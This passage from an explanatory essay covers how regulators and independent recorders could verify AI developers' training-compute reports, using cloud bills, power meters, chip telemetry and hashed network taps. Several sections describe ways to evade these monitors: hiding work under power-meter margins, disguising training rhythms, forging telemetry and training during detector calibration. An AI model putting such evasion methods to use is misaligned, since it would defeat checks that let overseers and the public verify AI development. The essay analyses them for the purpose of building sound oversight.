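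Town Crier, a system that Cornell researchers introduced in 2016, solves this by running the program that fetches the data in an enclave, a protected part of an Intel processor meant to keep out even the machine's owner. The program opens the secure session itself, so the session keys never leave the enclave, and then signs the data it receives. The chip supplies an attestation, a signed statement of what software the enclave is running. Anyone who trusts the chip and has checked the program can conclude that the data came from the named website. However, researchers have broken into such enclaves several times, so trust in the chip could be misplaced.

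DECO, from 2020, needs no special hardware, although a table in Caldarelli's paper groups it with systems that do. It divides the browser's role between a prover, who may see the page, and a verifier, who may not:

1. During the connection, each holds only a share of the key that authenticates messages, so the prover can't invent a page alone.
2. The prover commits to the encrypted response it received.
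3. Only then does the verifier reveal its share of the key. By this point the prover can no longer change the response.
4. The prover shows the page or gives a zero-knowledge proof, which demonstrates that a statement about hidden data is true without revealing the data.

With DECO, a developer could prove to a recorder that its account with a cloud company showed fewer than 60 million chip-hours last quarter, without revealing the exact number or the price. The cloud company doesn't have to cooperate, and its website handles the connection like any other. The proof convinces only the recorder who takes part in it, since a recorder who colluded with the developer could help forge it. Seven recorders who don't trust one another would therefore each have to carry out the procedure with the developer.

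If the hundred recorders used either system, they could show that the midnight file came from the developer's server. This would make it harder for the developer to deny having sent different files to different people. Both systems prove only where a figure came from, so the figures in the file could still be wrong.

Sometimes the source's own signed account is enough. Caldarelli gives the example of MIT, which puts academic records with its digital signature on the Bitcoin blockchain. Nobody else can produce that signature, and he finds it laughable that MIT would forge its own certificates. The signature also works well because MIT decides who has an MIT degree. An exchange is in a similar position with prices, since its own records show the trades it carried out. An AI developer's statement can settle what a model is called, but not how many operations went into training it.

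Proof of a record's origin can also be enough when the server belongs to someone whose interests oppose the developer's. Suppose the developer trained its model on rented chips and reports 8 × 10^25 operations for a run that took 3 × 10^26. If each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, the true run would cost about $417 million, compared with $111 million for the reported one. The cloud company would have to give up about $306 million, or collect it some other way, to issue a bill that matched the false figure. A proof that the bill came from the cloud company's server is therefore fairly good evidence of how many chip-hours the developer rented.

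The cloud company's record is weaker evidence of what the developer did with the chip-hours. The developer could say it used the other 153 million to serve customers. The two companies' interests are also less opposed if the cloud company owns part of the developer, as Amazon and Google own part of Anthropic.

### Who produces the readings in OracleSync

The recorders in OracleSync, the monitoring component of the decentralized computing network Ratio1, reach consensus on readings that each machine reports about itself. According to *Ratio1*, founders, team members and early adopters run the recorders, while the machines belong to the participants who connected them to the network.

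The network's software on each machine signs the messages it sends. A signature on a processor reading identifies the machine that sent it, but doesn't show that the processor was busy. An owner could alter the reading before the software signs it, but would have something to lose if caught. Owners must pass identity checks and buy a license, and the network can deactivate those who don't meet its standards.

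The recorders observe some other events directly. Machines regularly send a signal called a heartbeat to show that they are running, and a recorder can detect whether one has arrived. The recorders also jointly choose which machines will run a new job, so OracleSync's record of which machines got which jobs is first-hand. Its record of how hard the processors worked is still second-hand.

A frontier developer could give outsiders the same first-hand knowledge by letting them assign jobs in its data centers, but it's hard to imagine one agreeing. The network also pays owners for uptime and completed work, so a dishonest owner would want to exaggerate, whereas a developer close to a legal threshold would want to report too little. A test that detects idle machines reported as busy won't detect work that a developer hides by reporting its machines as idle.

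### What METR could check at Anthropic

A skilled reviewer with months of access can do much more than a program that downloads a file. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, had such access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR spent eleven weeks at the company with the equivalent of roughly two and a half full-time staff. The team interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal figures on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

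METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the speedup. Compute records would cover training compute, and METR's data on it came from Anthropic. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR worked from records and interviews. METR got more access than it expected, but Anthropic could decline individual requests.

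METR could test Anthropic's reasoning thoroughly. It redid the main calculation under different assumptions and got speed-ups ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times. When it included outside data from other developers' models, the estimate fell to 1.4, which raised a question about Anthropic's own figures. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been understated, or that Anthropic tunes its models less to benchmarks than its competitors do.

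METR could also compare what Anthropic told different readers. The company's public risk report in August put the speed-up from AI at less than a factor of two. The private version, as Brinsa describes it, gave a central estimate just below two but said a higher figure was plausible. METR calculated that one of the leading indicators implied 1.97. Using Anthropic's evidence, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

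The accuracy and completeness of that evidence were harder to check. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR lacked unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems and unreleased models, though Brinsa adds that METR hadn't asked to try those models. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety halfway through, so METR reached no conclusion about that division. Nothing here suggests that the compute data were false, but if they had been, Anthropic's own records would have been a poor way to find out. The interviews were probably better, because engineers who worked on a training run saw it firsthand, and it is harder to keep a false story consistent across fifteen people than to falsify one spreadsheet.

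METR has had similar limits before. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic provided redacted and unredacted drafts of its report, along with other material. METR acknowledged at the time that its practices wouldn't be robust if a developer tried to game the review. When METR (2026) assessed the model Claude Mythos 5.1 before release, it relied mainly on scores from 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview, all from Anthropic. It also ran a few tests over ten business days, through an online connection to the model. These gave it direct evidence of how the model behaved, but it still had to take Anthropic's word that this was the model the company would release.

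Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) says that the company has started to give a METR team "employee-like access". Anthropic wants evaluators to understand its systems about as well as it does. Someone who can look around freely is harder to mislead with selected files. But most employees learn from the company's logs how much compute a training run used, so an outsider with the same access would still depend on those logs.

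A separate problem is that Anthropic redacted METR's public report, removing most of the evidence that METR found most informative and saying it could help other developers move faster. METR could say that material had been removed and whether its findings depended on it. When a committee of the British House of Commons asked about the redactions, White (2026), Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, declined in a letter to provide the unredacted report. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off.

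If Anthropic had lifted every redaction, the committee could have checked METR's reasoning, but it would still have been reading data supplied by Anthropic. A reviewer with its own power meters could learn a great deal about the company but be forbidden to publish any of it. To help with the redactions, METR could publish a commitment for each removed table, so that anyone who saw the table later could confirm that METR had used that version.

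### A ladder of access

It would help if every signed observation stated how the recorder knew. There are roughly four possibilities, which depend less and less on the developer's word. Take again the developer that reports 8 × 10^25 operations for a run of 3 × 10^26:

1. The recorder copies the developer's figure. It signs 8 × 10^25, and the developer can't later pretend to have reported something else.
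2. The recorder reads a third party's records, such as the cloud company's bill. The bill shows 208 million chip-hours, when the reported run needed only about 56 million. The developer must now explain the difference or persuade the cloud company to falsify its accounts.
3. The recorder measures with its own instrument, for example by tracking the cluster's power use. Now the developer has to fool or tamper with a device that it doesn't own. The reading still has a margin of error, and may not show what the chips were computing.
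4. The recorder recomputes part of the training from the developer's saved files and compares the results. This tests whether the described calculation really produces the model, so it no longer has to infer the work from hours or electricity. It also requires access to the model and the training data, which developers guard closely.

A higher step can miss things that a lower one catches. Recomputation is the strongest check on work the developer has declared, but a recorder can't recompute a training run it doesn't know about. A cloud bill is a cruder check, but its total might reveal such a run. METR's work at Anthropic was mostly on the first step, although its interviews gave it some access to people who had seen the events. Its own tests of Mythos 5.1 belong on the third step.

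The second premise is therefore true of only some entries in a record. A group of recorders might measure total compute themselves but copy the list of deployed models from the developer. If they signed both under the same threshold rule, the two entries would look equally reliable.

A defender of the simpler system could reply that even copied figures are useful because they record the developer's account early. A company that reports its compute every week for a year commits to 52 figures before it knows which will matter. If a legislature sets a new threshold in September, the company can't change what it reported in March. If an invoice or a whistleblower later contradicts one of the figures, nobody has to argue about what the company originally reported. The European Commission can fine providers for supplying incorrect information, and a signed, dated copy would make such a case easier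 to prove.

This is a good reason to collect copied figures, but not to build a large network. One reliable timestamping service would provide most of the benefit, and additional recorders would mainly protect against a service that lost or backdated its copy. If the developer submits commitments instead of readable figures, the recorders should accept only one for each training run. Otherwise the developer could register one commitment to 8 × 10^25 and another to 3 × 10^26, and later open whichever suited it. An early record also exposes a lie only if separate evidence turns up afterwards, so a developer that expects none can report a false figure every week with little risk.

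## Measuring how much computation took place

Even an honest recorder standing inside the data center can't watch training compute add up, because no instrument outside the chips counts operations. A cloud company's bill counts chip-hours and an electricity meter counts kilowatt-hours. Somebody then has to convert these into operations, and the usual formula is

training compute = number of chips × peak speed × utilization × time.

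Utilization is the average fraction of peak speed that the chips achieve. It stays well below 100 percent because chips often wait for data from memory or for an earlier step to finish.

Suppose a developer trains a model for 90 days on 20,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 operations a second, which is about the speed of NVIDIA's H100. Ninety days is 7,776,000 seconds. At 40 percent utilization the run takes

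20,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 6.2 × 10^25 operations.

At 30 percent utilization the total would be 4.7 × 10^25 operations, and at 50 percent it would be 7.8 × 10^25. The uncertainty can be larger than this. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025) reports that utilization in language model training typically falls between 20 and 60 percent. Someone who knew the chips and the days exactly, but not how efficiently the developer used them, could only say that the run took between 3.1 × 10^25 and 9.3 × 10^25 operations.

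Peak speed is also uncertain because it depends on how many bits the chip uses to store each number. Going from 16 bits to 8 roughly doubles it. If the developer trained in 8-bit format at the same 40 percent utilization, the same chips would have done 1.2 × 10^26 operations in the same 90 days, which is above California's threshold of 10^26. Someone counting chips from the outside would not notice the difference.

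### Comparing the developer's own figures

Training compute can also be calculated from the model. A parameter is one of the adjustable numbers that training sets, and a token is a word or a piece of one. To process a token, a model does about two operations for each parameter. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more, so

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

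Training a model with 500 billion parameters on 20.7 trillion tokens would therefore take 6.2 × 10^25 operations, the same as in the example above. If a model uses only some of its parameters for each token, only those count. This simple formula works well. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, it gives 3.8 × 10^25 operations, while a detailed calculation gives 4.06 × 10^25.

Honest estimates can differ because they count different things. Chips sometimes repeat a calculation because that is quicker than storing the result and fetching it again. If they repeat the whole first pass through the model, they do eight operations per parameter per token instead of six. Baker and colleagues therefore separate model operations, which exclude repeats, from hardware operations, which include them. Recorders need to know which they are reporting, since the hardware count in this case is a third higher.

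Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators ask developers for both a hardware-based and a parameter-based estimate and compare them. They wrote their study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, but it doesn't represent the Commission's position. The two estimates can differ by up to a factor of 2 even when the developer is honest, while a gap of more than tenfold would be evidence that the developer wasn't complying. Gaps between those thresholds are hard to interpret. The developer in the earlier examples, which reported 8 × 10^25 operations for a run of 3 × 10^26, understated its computation by a factor of 3.75, which falls in that range.

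That developer could also eliminate the gap by dividing both the training days and the training tokens it reports by 3.75, so that both formulas give 8 × 10^25. Erben and colleagues acknowledge that comparing figures won't detect fraudulent reporting, because the developer supplies all the inputs. A regulator could add a third estimate based on the energy consumption that the AI Act makes developers document, but the developer would supply that figure too.

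One check they mention doesn't rely on the developer's numbers. Models trained with more compute tend to score better on tests, so a regulator could roughly estimate a model's training compute from its scores. But developers keep finding ways to get the same scores with less compute, so a model that scores surprisingly well might have been trained with more compute than its developer reported, or just trained more efficiently.

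### What a cloud company can see

A cloud company bills customers for chip-hours, so it already knows how many chips of each type a developer rented and for how long. It may also know how the chips were connected and how much data moved between them. The developer doesn't control these records, so the cloud company is the most obvious candidate for a recorder.

In the example, the bill would show 43.2 million chip-hours. Converting this into operations gives only an upper bound. At full speed the chips could have done 1.56 × 10^26 operations in 16-bit format, and at 60 percent utilization 9.3 × 10^25. There is no lower bound, because the developer might have spent some of the hours serving customers or on experiments that it later abandoned. (Erben and colleagues would leave abandoned experiments out of a model's total.)

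An upper bound can show that a developer stayed below a regulatory threshold. Anyone who rented fewer than 2.8 million of these chip-hours can't have reached the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations in 16-bit format, even with perfect utilization. But a developer that wants to avoid regulation will report too little, and an upper bound can't disprove a figure that is too low. At most, it gives the regulator a reason to ask what the other hours were used for.

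The cloud company's other records help to answer this. If a customer had tens of thousands of chips joined by a fast network for two months, it was probably training a large model, since companies can serve users from smaller groups of chips in many places. Data on traffic within the cluster would narrow the estimate further. Erben and colleagues think this is technically feasible because cloud companies already collect much of the data needed.

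The legal side looks harder because about three-quarters of data centers are outside Europe, so the EU would have to enforce its law abroad or get help from other governments. Erben and colleagues suggest a voluntary version in which developers ask their cloud companies for records to support their own figures. This would suit honest developers just below a threshold, but a dishonest one wouldn't ask, or would split its training among several cloud companies and ask only one.

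All of this assumes that the cloud company and the developer are separate, but Google develops the Gemini models and also runs one of the largest cloud businesses, and xAI trained models on its own cluster in Memphis. Erben and colleagues note that cloud records may be worth less when the two businesses are closely integrated or belong to the same company. This is mostly because a false invoice between divisions of one company costs the owner nothing, since the money only moves from one division to the other. In the earlier example, a separate cloud company would have had to give up about $306 million in revenue to issue a false bill. A cloud division with the same owner as the developer isn't independent of it and shouldn't count as a recorder.

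Partial ownership is harder to judge. A cloud company that owns 10 percent of a developer would lose a lot by forgiving a $306 million bill, and its auditors might notice. But even if it reports the chip-hours correctly, it could choose not to look into what they were used for, which is what regulators most need to know. It seems reasonable to accept such a company's billing figures, which auditors also check, but not its opinion on how the customer used the chips.

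When no independent cloud company is involved, a regulator can turn to the developer's suppliers, because even a developer with its own data center usually buys chips and electricity from someone else.

### What electricity meters can show

If each chip, with its share of the cooling and other equipment, draws 1.4 kilowatts, then 20,000 chips draw 28 megawatts and use about 60 million kilowatt-hours in 90 days. A utility could easily tell this cluster from one half its size. To count chip-hours more exactly, Baker and colleagues suggest metering the units that distribute power to the servers and protecting the meters with cameras and tamper-evident packaging. Inspectors would also have to look for hidden cables and unmetered generators.

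Working out the number of operations from the energy is much harder. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured how much energy an NVIDIA A100 chip uses per operation. The highest figure was 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), for 32-bit arithmetic on numbers chosen to make the circuits switch as much as possible. The lowest was 0.79 picojoules, for 8-bit arithmetic on zeros. The same amount of energy could therefore power about 25 times as many operations in the second case as in the first.

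They then asked how much undeclared work an operator could do without the meter showing anything suspicious. They assumed that the verifier trusts the meter and has somehow confirmed that the declared work took place in 16-bit format. Their reasoning goes like this:

1. Declared 16-bit work can honestly cost anywhere from 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules per operation, depending on the numbers involved. The verifier has to accept a reading at the top of this range.
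2. If the declared work really runs at the bottom of the range, the operator can spend the difference on hidden work.
3. The power that a chip uses apart from its calculations also varies, by up to 41 watts, and this leaves some more room.
4. A hidden 8-bit operation adds as little as 0.51 picojoules.

Let h be the declared work as a fraction of what the chip could do at full speed in 16-bit format. On the same scale, the energy left over allows hidden work of up to

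h × (2.19 − 1.10) / 0.51 + 0.26.

The hidden work also has to fit into the time the declared work leaves free. Since 8-bit operations run twice as fast, this limits it to 2 × (1 − h). The worst case for the verifier is h = 0.42, where the two limits meet at 1.16. A power meter alone therefore can't rule out hidden work equal to 116 percent of the most the chip could have done in its declared format.

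This figure is pessimistic because it assumes the operator gets the most favorable value in every range at once, and because operations on zeros don't compute anything useful. When Kimpson and colleagues ran an actual attack on a chip, it hid 41 percent of capacity. They also calculated that the limit drops to 5.9 percent if the verifier can re-run the declared work on its own hardware, the hidden work has to resemble a real language model, and the chip can't have been cold and idle. However, re-running the work helps very little unless the verifier also knows what clock speed the operator's chips ran at, and there isn't yet a deployable way to find that out.

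These are measurements of single chips, and Kimpson and colleagues don't offer a limit for a whole data center. As a rough illustration, though, 41 percent of the example cluster's capacity is 6.4 × 10^25 operations, slightly more than the declared run, and 5.9 percent is 9.2 × 10^24, just short of the EU's threshold. So even under very favorable conditions, a developer could hide nearly enough computation to train a model that meets that threshold.

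Meters are better at showing what kind of work the chips were doing. During training, thousands of chips calculate at the same time and then pause to exchange results, about once a second, so the building's power use rises and falls in a steady rhythm. Serving customers doesn't produce this pattern because requests arrive at random. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a detector that follows the rhythm even when it drifts. The meter can sit outside the operator's control and needs only two readings a second. The detector found at least 96 percent of undisguised training runs from five minutes of data, with a false alarm rate of 1 percent.

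An operator can try to hide training by disturbing the rhythm. The best disguise found hid training in up to 73 percent of five-minute samples, but over a full day the detector still caught at least 87 percent of the runs. In small-scale tests, the disguise also increased the compute needed to train a model to the same standard by 93 to 267 percent. The main weakness of this work is that the power data came from a simulation, not a real data center. Other machinery with a similar rhythm can also set off the detector.

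Sensors closer to the chip pick up more detail. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power cables of one NVIDIA H200 and took five-second recordings. Their classifier distinguished training, serving and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy, including for models it hadn't seen. A probe like this belongs to the auditor, but somebody has to install and guard it, and a large cluster would need many.

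In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) fitted a detector using only recordings of permitted work, so that it would flag anything unfamiliar. It flagged at least 99.9 percent of the stretches that contained forbidden training, even when the training was disguised in five different ways. But if the operator secretly trains a model while the verifier is making those first recordings, the detector can end up classifying training as normal. It may then miss hidden training later, with no sign that anything is wrong. Recorders should therefore supervise the calibration as carefully as the measurements.

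These detectors can tighten the estimate from a cloud bill, although they do not count operations. If only 30 million of the 43.2 million chip-hours look like training, the upper bound at 60 percent utilization falls from 9.3 × 10^25 to 6.5 × 10^25 operations. The detectors also provide a lower bound, which the bill alone does not, because those 30 million hours must have involved some minimum amount of training.

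### Readings from the chips themselves

AI chips constantly report their own power use, temperature, clock speed and memory use. Data centers use these readings, called telemetry, to spot faults. For *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) collected nine readings once a second during 1,404 runs on nine types of NVIDIA chip. Their classifier can tell training from other work with 98.2 percent accuracy when the operator acts in good faith. The method doesn't slow the chips down or reveal anything about the model or its data.

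They also acted as an uncooperative operator and disguised training in 20 general ways. The classifier learned to detect nearly all the disguises it was trained on but was less reliable against new ones. In the hardest cases, where the operator had studied an earlier version of the classifier, it identified between 43 and 87 percent of the training. Training spread over several chips was much easier to detect than training on a single chip, which is encouraging because no one trains a frontier model on one chip.

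These results depend on the readings being real. The operator's software normally collects them, and Gargiulo and Kulp point out that it could invent readings or replay old ones from a permitted job. Honest recorders would then sign the forged readings. To prevent this, Rahman and Tajdari's method would need chips that protect the readings from tampering and sign them, and proof that nobody has replaced the monitoring software. Kimpson and colleagues write that such protected channels don't exist yet. The problem is smaller when a developer rents its chips, because the cloud company can then collect the readings itself.

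Telemetry is also easy to misread. NVIDIA's "utilization" reading shows how much of the time a chip was busy, not how close it came to its peak speed. A chip can be busy 100 percent of the time and still reach only 30 percent of its peak speed, so this number can't go directly into the compute formula.

Some researchers have looked for signals that don't depend on the chip's own reports. In *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) consider settings where both the chip and the computer around it may be untrustworthy. Changes in timing and memory delays still give some indication of how heavily a chip is working. This could help show that a supposedly idle chip is busy, but it doesn't measure how many operations the chip performed.

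A log that the chip itself keeps and signs would probably be the best long-term source. Baker and colleagues expect functions built into chips to eventually allow the smallest margins of error, because a chip can record its number format and clock speed directly, while an outside meter can only estimate them. But this approach has serious drawbacks. The verifier has to trust whoever designed and made the chip, many of the security problems are unsolved, and companies might have to replace the chips they already have.

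On November 30, 2026, NVIDIA said that it would require neoclouds (smaller cloud companies that mostly rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence tool. The tool lets customers verify the identity and location of their chips for US export-control audits, and it covers over 100,000 data center chips so far. Although it wasn't designed to measure compute, it could supply the first number in the formula, the number of chips, and NVIDIA has no obvious reason to understate how many a customer has.

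Scher and Thiergart (2024) argue in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that physical access can often stand in for technology that isn't ready. Inspectors could start now by visiting a data center, counting its chips and setting up cameras to make sure that none leave. Most of the technical methods they reviewed needed years of research first. Hardware failures would also complicate detailed logging. In a cluster of 100,000 chips, some piece of hardware fails about every half hour, so Erben and colleagues recommend that regulators accept averages instead of a separate log for each chip. The developer could still publish a commitment to the full logs, which would let recorders ask for a few of them later.

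### What the recorders can agree on

The different recorders mostly supply different parts of the formula:

| Part of the formula | Who could observe it | How well |
|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | Inspectors, the chipmaker, the cloud company | Almost exactly |
| Time in use | The cloud company, electricity meters | Closely |
| Time spent on training | Power sensors, telemetry | Fairly well, unless the operator hides it |
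| Peak speed | Anyone with the data sheet | Within a factor of 2 if the number format is unknown |
| Utilization | The developer, and perhaps future on-chip logs | Usually assumed to be 20 to 60 percent |

This creates a problem for the threshold rule. In the earlier examples of the median, honest recorders differed by only a few percent, but real recorders using different instruments could easily differ by a factor of 2 or 3 without anyone lying. The median's guarantee would then be of little use, and a 10 percent tolerance would block almost every entry.

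Each recorder could report the range of values that its evidence allows, and the rule could accept the developer's figure if it falls inside at least k of the n ranges. Recorders would then agree when their ranges overlap. The rule would have to limit how wide a range can be, because otherwise a lazy or bribed recorder could report "between zero and 10^30" and support any developer's figure. A cloud bill alone gives an upper limit but no lower one, so it should count as evidence against a figure that is too high but not as support for one that is low.

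The developer in the earlier example reports 8 × 10^25 operations for a run of 3 × 10^26. Its cloud bill shows 208 million chip-hours, which doesn't contradict the report. But if power sensors detect the power pattern typical of training in at least 90 percent of those hours, the run used at least 1.35 × 10^26 operations, even at 20 percent utilization. The reported figure is below the range, so the rule rejects it. The developer would then have to show that its utilization was unusually poor or that the hours went into several models instead of one, and checking either claim requires examining the computation itself. These recorders would still have accepted a report of 1.5 × 10^26, half the true amount.

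It might be better for recorders to vote on chip-hours rather than operations. A cloud company, an inspector and a set of meters can all estimate chip-hours, and their estimates could plausibly agree to within a few percent, so the median would work as designed. A published rule could then convert the agreed number into operations by assuming, say, 60 percent utilization, and a developer that thought this too high could submit evidence for a lower figure. Baker and colleagues describe a similar calculation in reverse, which uses the declared operations to estimate how many chip-hours they should have taken. In the 90-day example, the developer ran its chips at 40 percent utilization, so a verifier who assumed 50 percent would expect 34.6 million chip-hours and find 43.2 million. The extra 8.6 million would be enough to train another model above the EU's threshold, although lower utilization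 was the only cause of the difference. To reduce such false alarms, Baker and colleagues suggest helping developers reach the assumed efficiency.

Adding more recorders of the same kind doesn't reduce the uncertainty in converting energy to operations. Seven meters on the same cable might agree on the energy to within 1 percent and protect against tampering with two of them. But if the conversion is based on 16-bit arithmetic and the developer used 8-bit, all seven estimates of the number of operations will be wrong by the same factor.

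Erben and colleagues say that any rule based on compute should allow a margin of error, but a developer can deliberately exploit that margin. If recorders accept any figure within a factor of 2, a developer can report a run of 1.6 × 10^26 as 9 × 10^25 and stay below California's threshold. To catch every model above 10^26, a regulator would have to look more closely at every model reported at 5 × 10^25 or more.

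## Checking that the computation was the one declared

A power meter or a cloud bill can show that 20,000 chips were running for 90 days, but not what they were computing. Suppose a developer declares that it trained model M on a certain collection of text. The chips would have used about as much electricity training another model of the same size, or training M on text that the developer had promised to leave out. Kimpson and colleagues point out that the operator also chooses the number format and data of any hidden work, and that the meter can't identify either.

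To check what the chips computed, recorders need evidence of the inputs and outputs, and someone has to repeat at least part of the computation. This is difficult because the inputs and outputs include customers' conversations and the model itself, which developers won't simply hand over.

### Commit, challenge and replay

Cankaya (2026), in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, describes a way around this. The design, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is meant for an agreement between rival countries that don't trust each other's computers. A single customer's request would go through three stages:

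1. Commit. The request enters the data center and the model's answer leaves it. A device on the cable hashes all the traffic and sends only the hashes to an outside recorder. The developer keeps the traffic itself, with a list of which hashes belong to which request.
2. Challenge. Days or months later, the recorder picks some of the hashes at random. The developer must supply the data behind them and state which model, software and chips it used. This material goes into a sealed computer room inside the data center, and the recorder never sees it.
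3. Replay. Computers in that room confirm that the data match the hashes. They then run the declared model on the same request and compare the result with the answer that left the building.

The developer must commit before it learns which requests it will have to defend, so that it can't change them afterward.

The hashes also come from the traffic itself, so the recorders have evidence derived from the work's actual inputs and outputs. In the earlier example, the hundred recorders who signed the developer's midnight file saw only a description of the day's work. Recorders who hold the hashes still depend on the developer to explain what the hashes stand for.

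A challenge can fail in three ways. If the developer can't produce data that match the hash, it fails the challenge outright. If the replay gives a different answer, the developer may have declared the wrong model, or there may have been a technical fault. If the computers in the room disagree with one another, the challenge produces no result. Cankaya would have the parties investigate the last two cases under a procedure agreed beforehand. Otherwise a cheater could blame every mismatch on a malfunction, or a harmless bug could wreck the agreement.

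### A recorder on the cable

The device that makes the hashes has to satisfy two parties who distrust each other. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a design called the Secure Gateway Device, which sits on the links between the data center and the outside world. Incoming traffic is usually encrypted, so the device goes just behind the gateway that decrypts it, where it can read requests on their way to the chips. Answers pass through the device on their way out.

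The device hashes the message contents in groups of network packets, but not the packet headers, which hold technical details such as port numbers. Someone could hide a message in those details, so the device overwrites them with random values. It also sends packets out on a fixed schedule, because their timing could carry a hidden message too.

If the developer built this device, the recorder would worry that it skipped some of the traffic. If the recorder built it, the developer would worry that it sent out customers' data disguised as hashes. The obvious solution is a chip that both sides trust, but a chip can contain hidden changes that are extremely hard to find. Cankaya and colleagues instead let each side check the other's equipment:

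1. The recorder's processor computes the hashes and sends them out through an optical fiber.
2. A passive splitter in the fiber divides the light into two identical copies, one for the recorder and one for the developer.
3. The developer has its own copy of the traffic, so it computes the same hashes and compares. If they all match, the recorder's processor sent nothing else.
4. The hashes also pass through equipment that belongs to the developer, which re-sends them at its own pace so that their timing can't carry a message. A second splitter lets the recorder's processor confirm that this equipment didn't alter them.

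The device generates the random values for the headers by combining a number from each side. Both sides commit to their numbers before either reveals one, so neither can choose the result.

Every processor in this design therefore has one side that relies on it and another that checks it. Both sides need to trust only simple optical parts, such as splitters. A common type of splitter is two glass fibers fused together, which an inspector can examine under a microscope.

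The design could also work with a threshold rule, although Cankaya and colleagues don't propose this. More splitters could feed the same traffic to seven recorders, each with its own hashing processor. Honest recorders would all get the same hash, so the rule could count identical hashes. Estimates of training compute can't be counted this way because they vary from one instrument to another.

The Secure Gateway Device is still a design, and Cankaya and colleagues say it needs empirical validation. Their software simulation handled about 39 megabits a second, while a typical link at the edge of a data center carries 100 gigabits, roughly 2,500 times as much. They argue that closing this gap is mostly a matter of engineering, since stock exchanges already use specialized hardware to record traffic at such speeds, and other researchers have built equipment that cleans packet headers. They expect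 a demonstration to take a small team a few months. Cankaya estimates in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that the upfront cost of taps at the edge of a data center is less than 0.01 percent of the cost of the site.

Taps between the chips would reveal more, because they could capture the numbers that chips exchange during training, but they are much harder to build. Baker and colleagues consider traffic of between 100 gigabytes and a terabyte a second at each tap, enough to fill a one-terabyte drive within about ten seconds. The taps would therefore have to keep random samples or process the data as it arrived.

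A device at the edge monitors only what crosses the edge, so it can't directly detect hidden work whose results stay inside. It is meant to stop the developer from getting those results out, which works only if guards and inspectors make sure there is no other way out of the building. Some information can still leave unrecorded, so these measures can limit how much a developer could gain from hidden work but can't prove that there was none.

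### How many challenges are enough

Replaying every request would require a second data center, but a small random sample can be surprisingly effective. Suppose that a fraction p of the records are false. A random challenge misses the false ones with probability 1 − p, and k independent challenges all miss them with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of finding at least one false record is therefore

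1 − (1 − p)^k.

Cankaya and colleagues give the example of a developer that misreports 0.1 percent of its records. With 3,200 challenges, the recorder has about a 96 percent chance of catching the developer, because the chance of missing every misreported record is 0.999^3,200, or about 4 percent. This chance doesn't depend on the total number of records, so 3,200 challenges are enough for a million records or a trillion.

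A larger lie takes far fewer challenges to detect. In the midnight file, an untested version of the model had answered 30 percent of the requests that the developer listed under version 4. Ten challenges would find at least one of those requests with 97 percent probability, as long as replaying a request can distinguish the two versions.

At 40 percent utilization, the 20,000-chip cluster from the earlier example performs about 2.5 × 10^26 training operations in a year. A hidden training run of 10^25 operations, the EU's threshold, would be 4 percent of that. If the developer disguised the run as ordinary work and each record covered the same amount of computation, 75 challenges would expose it with 95 percent probability. A cluster ten times as large would need about 750, because the same run would be only 0.4 percent of the total.

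Sampling works much less well when a developer needs to falsify only one record. If that record is one of a billion, 3,200 challenges have about a 3 in a million chance of finding it. The formula also assumes that checking a false record always exposes it, which depends on how exactly the computation can be repeated.

### Recomputing without exposing secrets

A replay can be informative even if it doesn't match the original exactly. *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* proposes measuring how much of an output the declared computation fails to explain. A language model produces its answer one token at a time, choosing each from a list of candidates with different probabilities. If a replay on the recorded inputs shows that a token was certain, that token can't carry a hidden message. If the replay gives the token a probability of q, up to −log₂ q bits of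 information are unexplained, which is one bit at a probability of one half and three bits at one eighth.

Adding this up over a random sample of outputs gives an upper limit on how much information about undeclared work the developer could have sent out. A strict replay either passes or fails, but this method gives partial credit for a close prediction, so it still works when small numerical differences make an exact match impossible.

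The proposal gives three ways to do the recomputation without exposing anyone's secrets. The developer can recompute the output on its own machines inside an enclosure that the verifier controls. Or the verifier can bring its own machines into an enclosure that the developer controls, which keeps the machines from sending the data out. The third option is a zero-knowledge proof of the computation.

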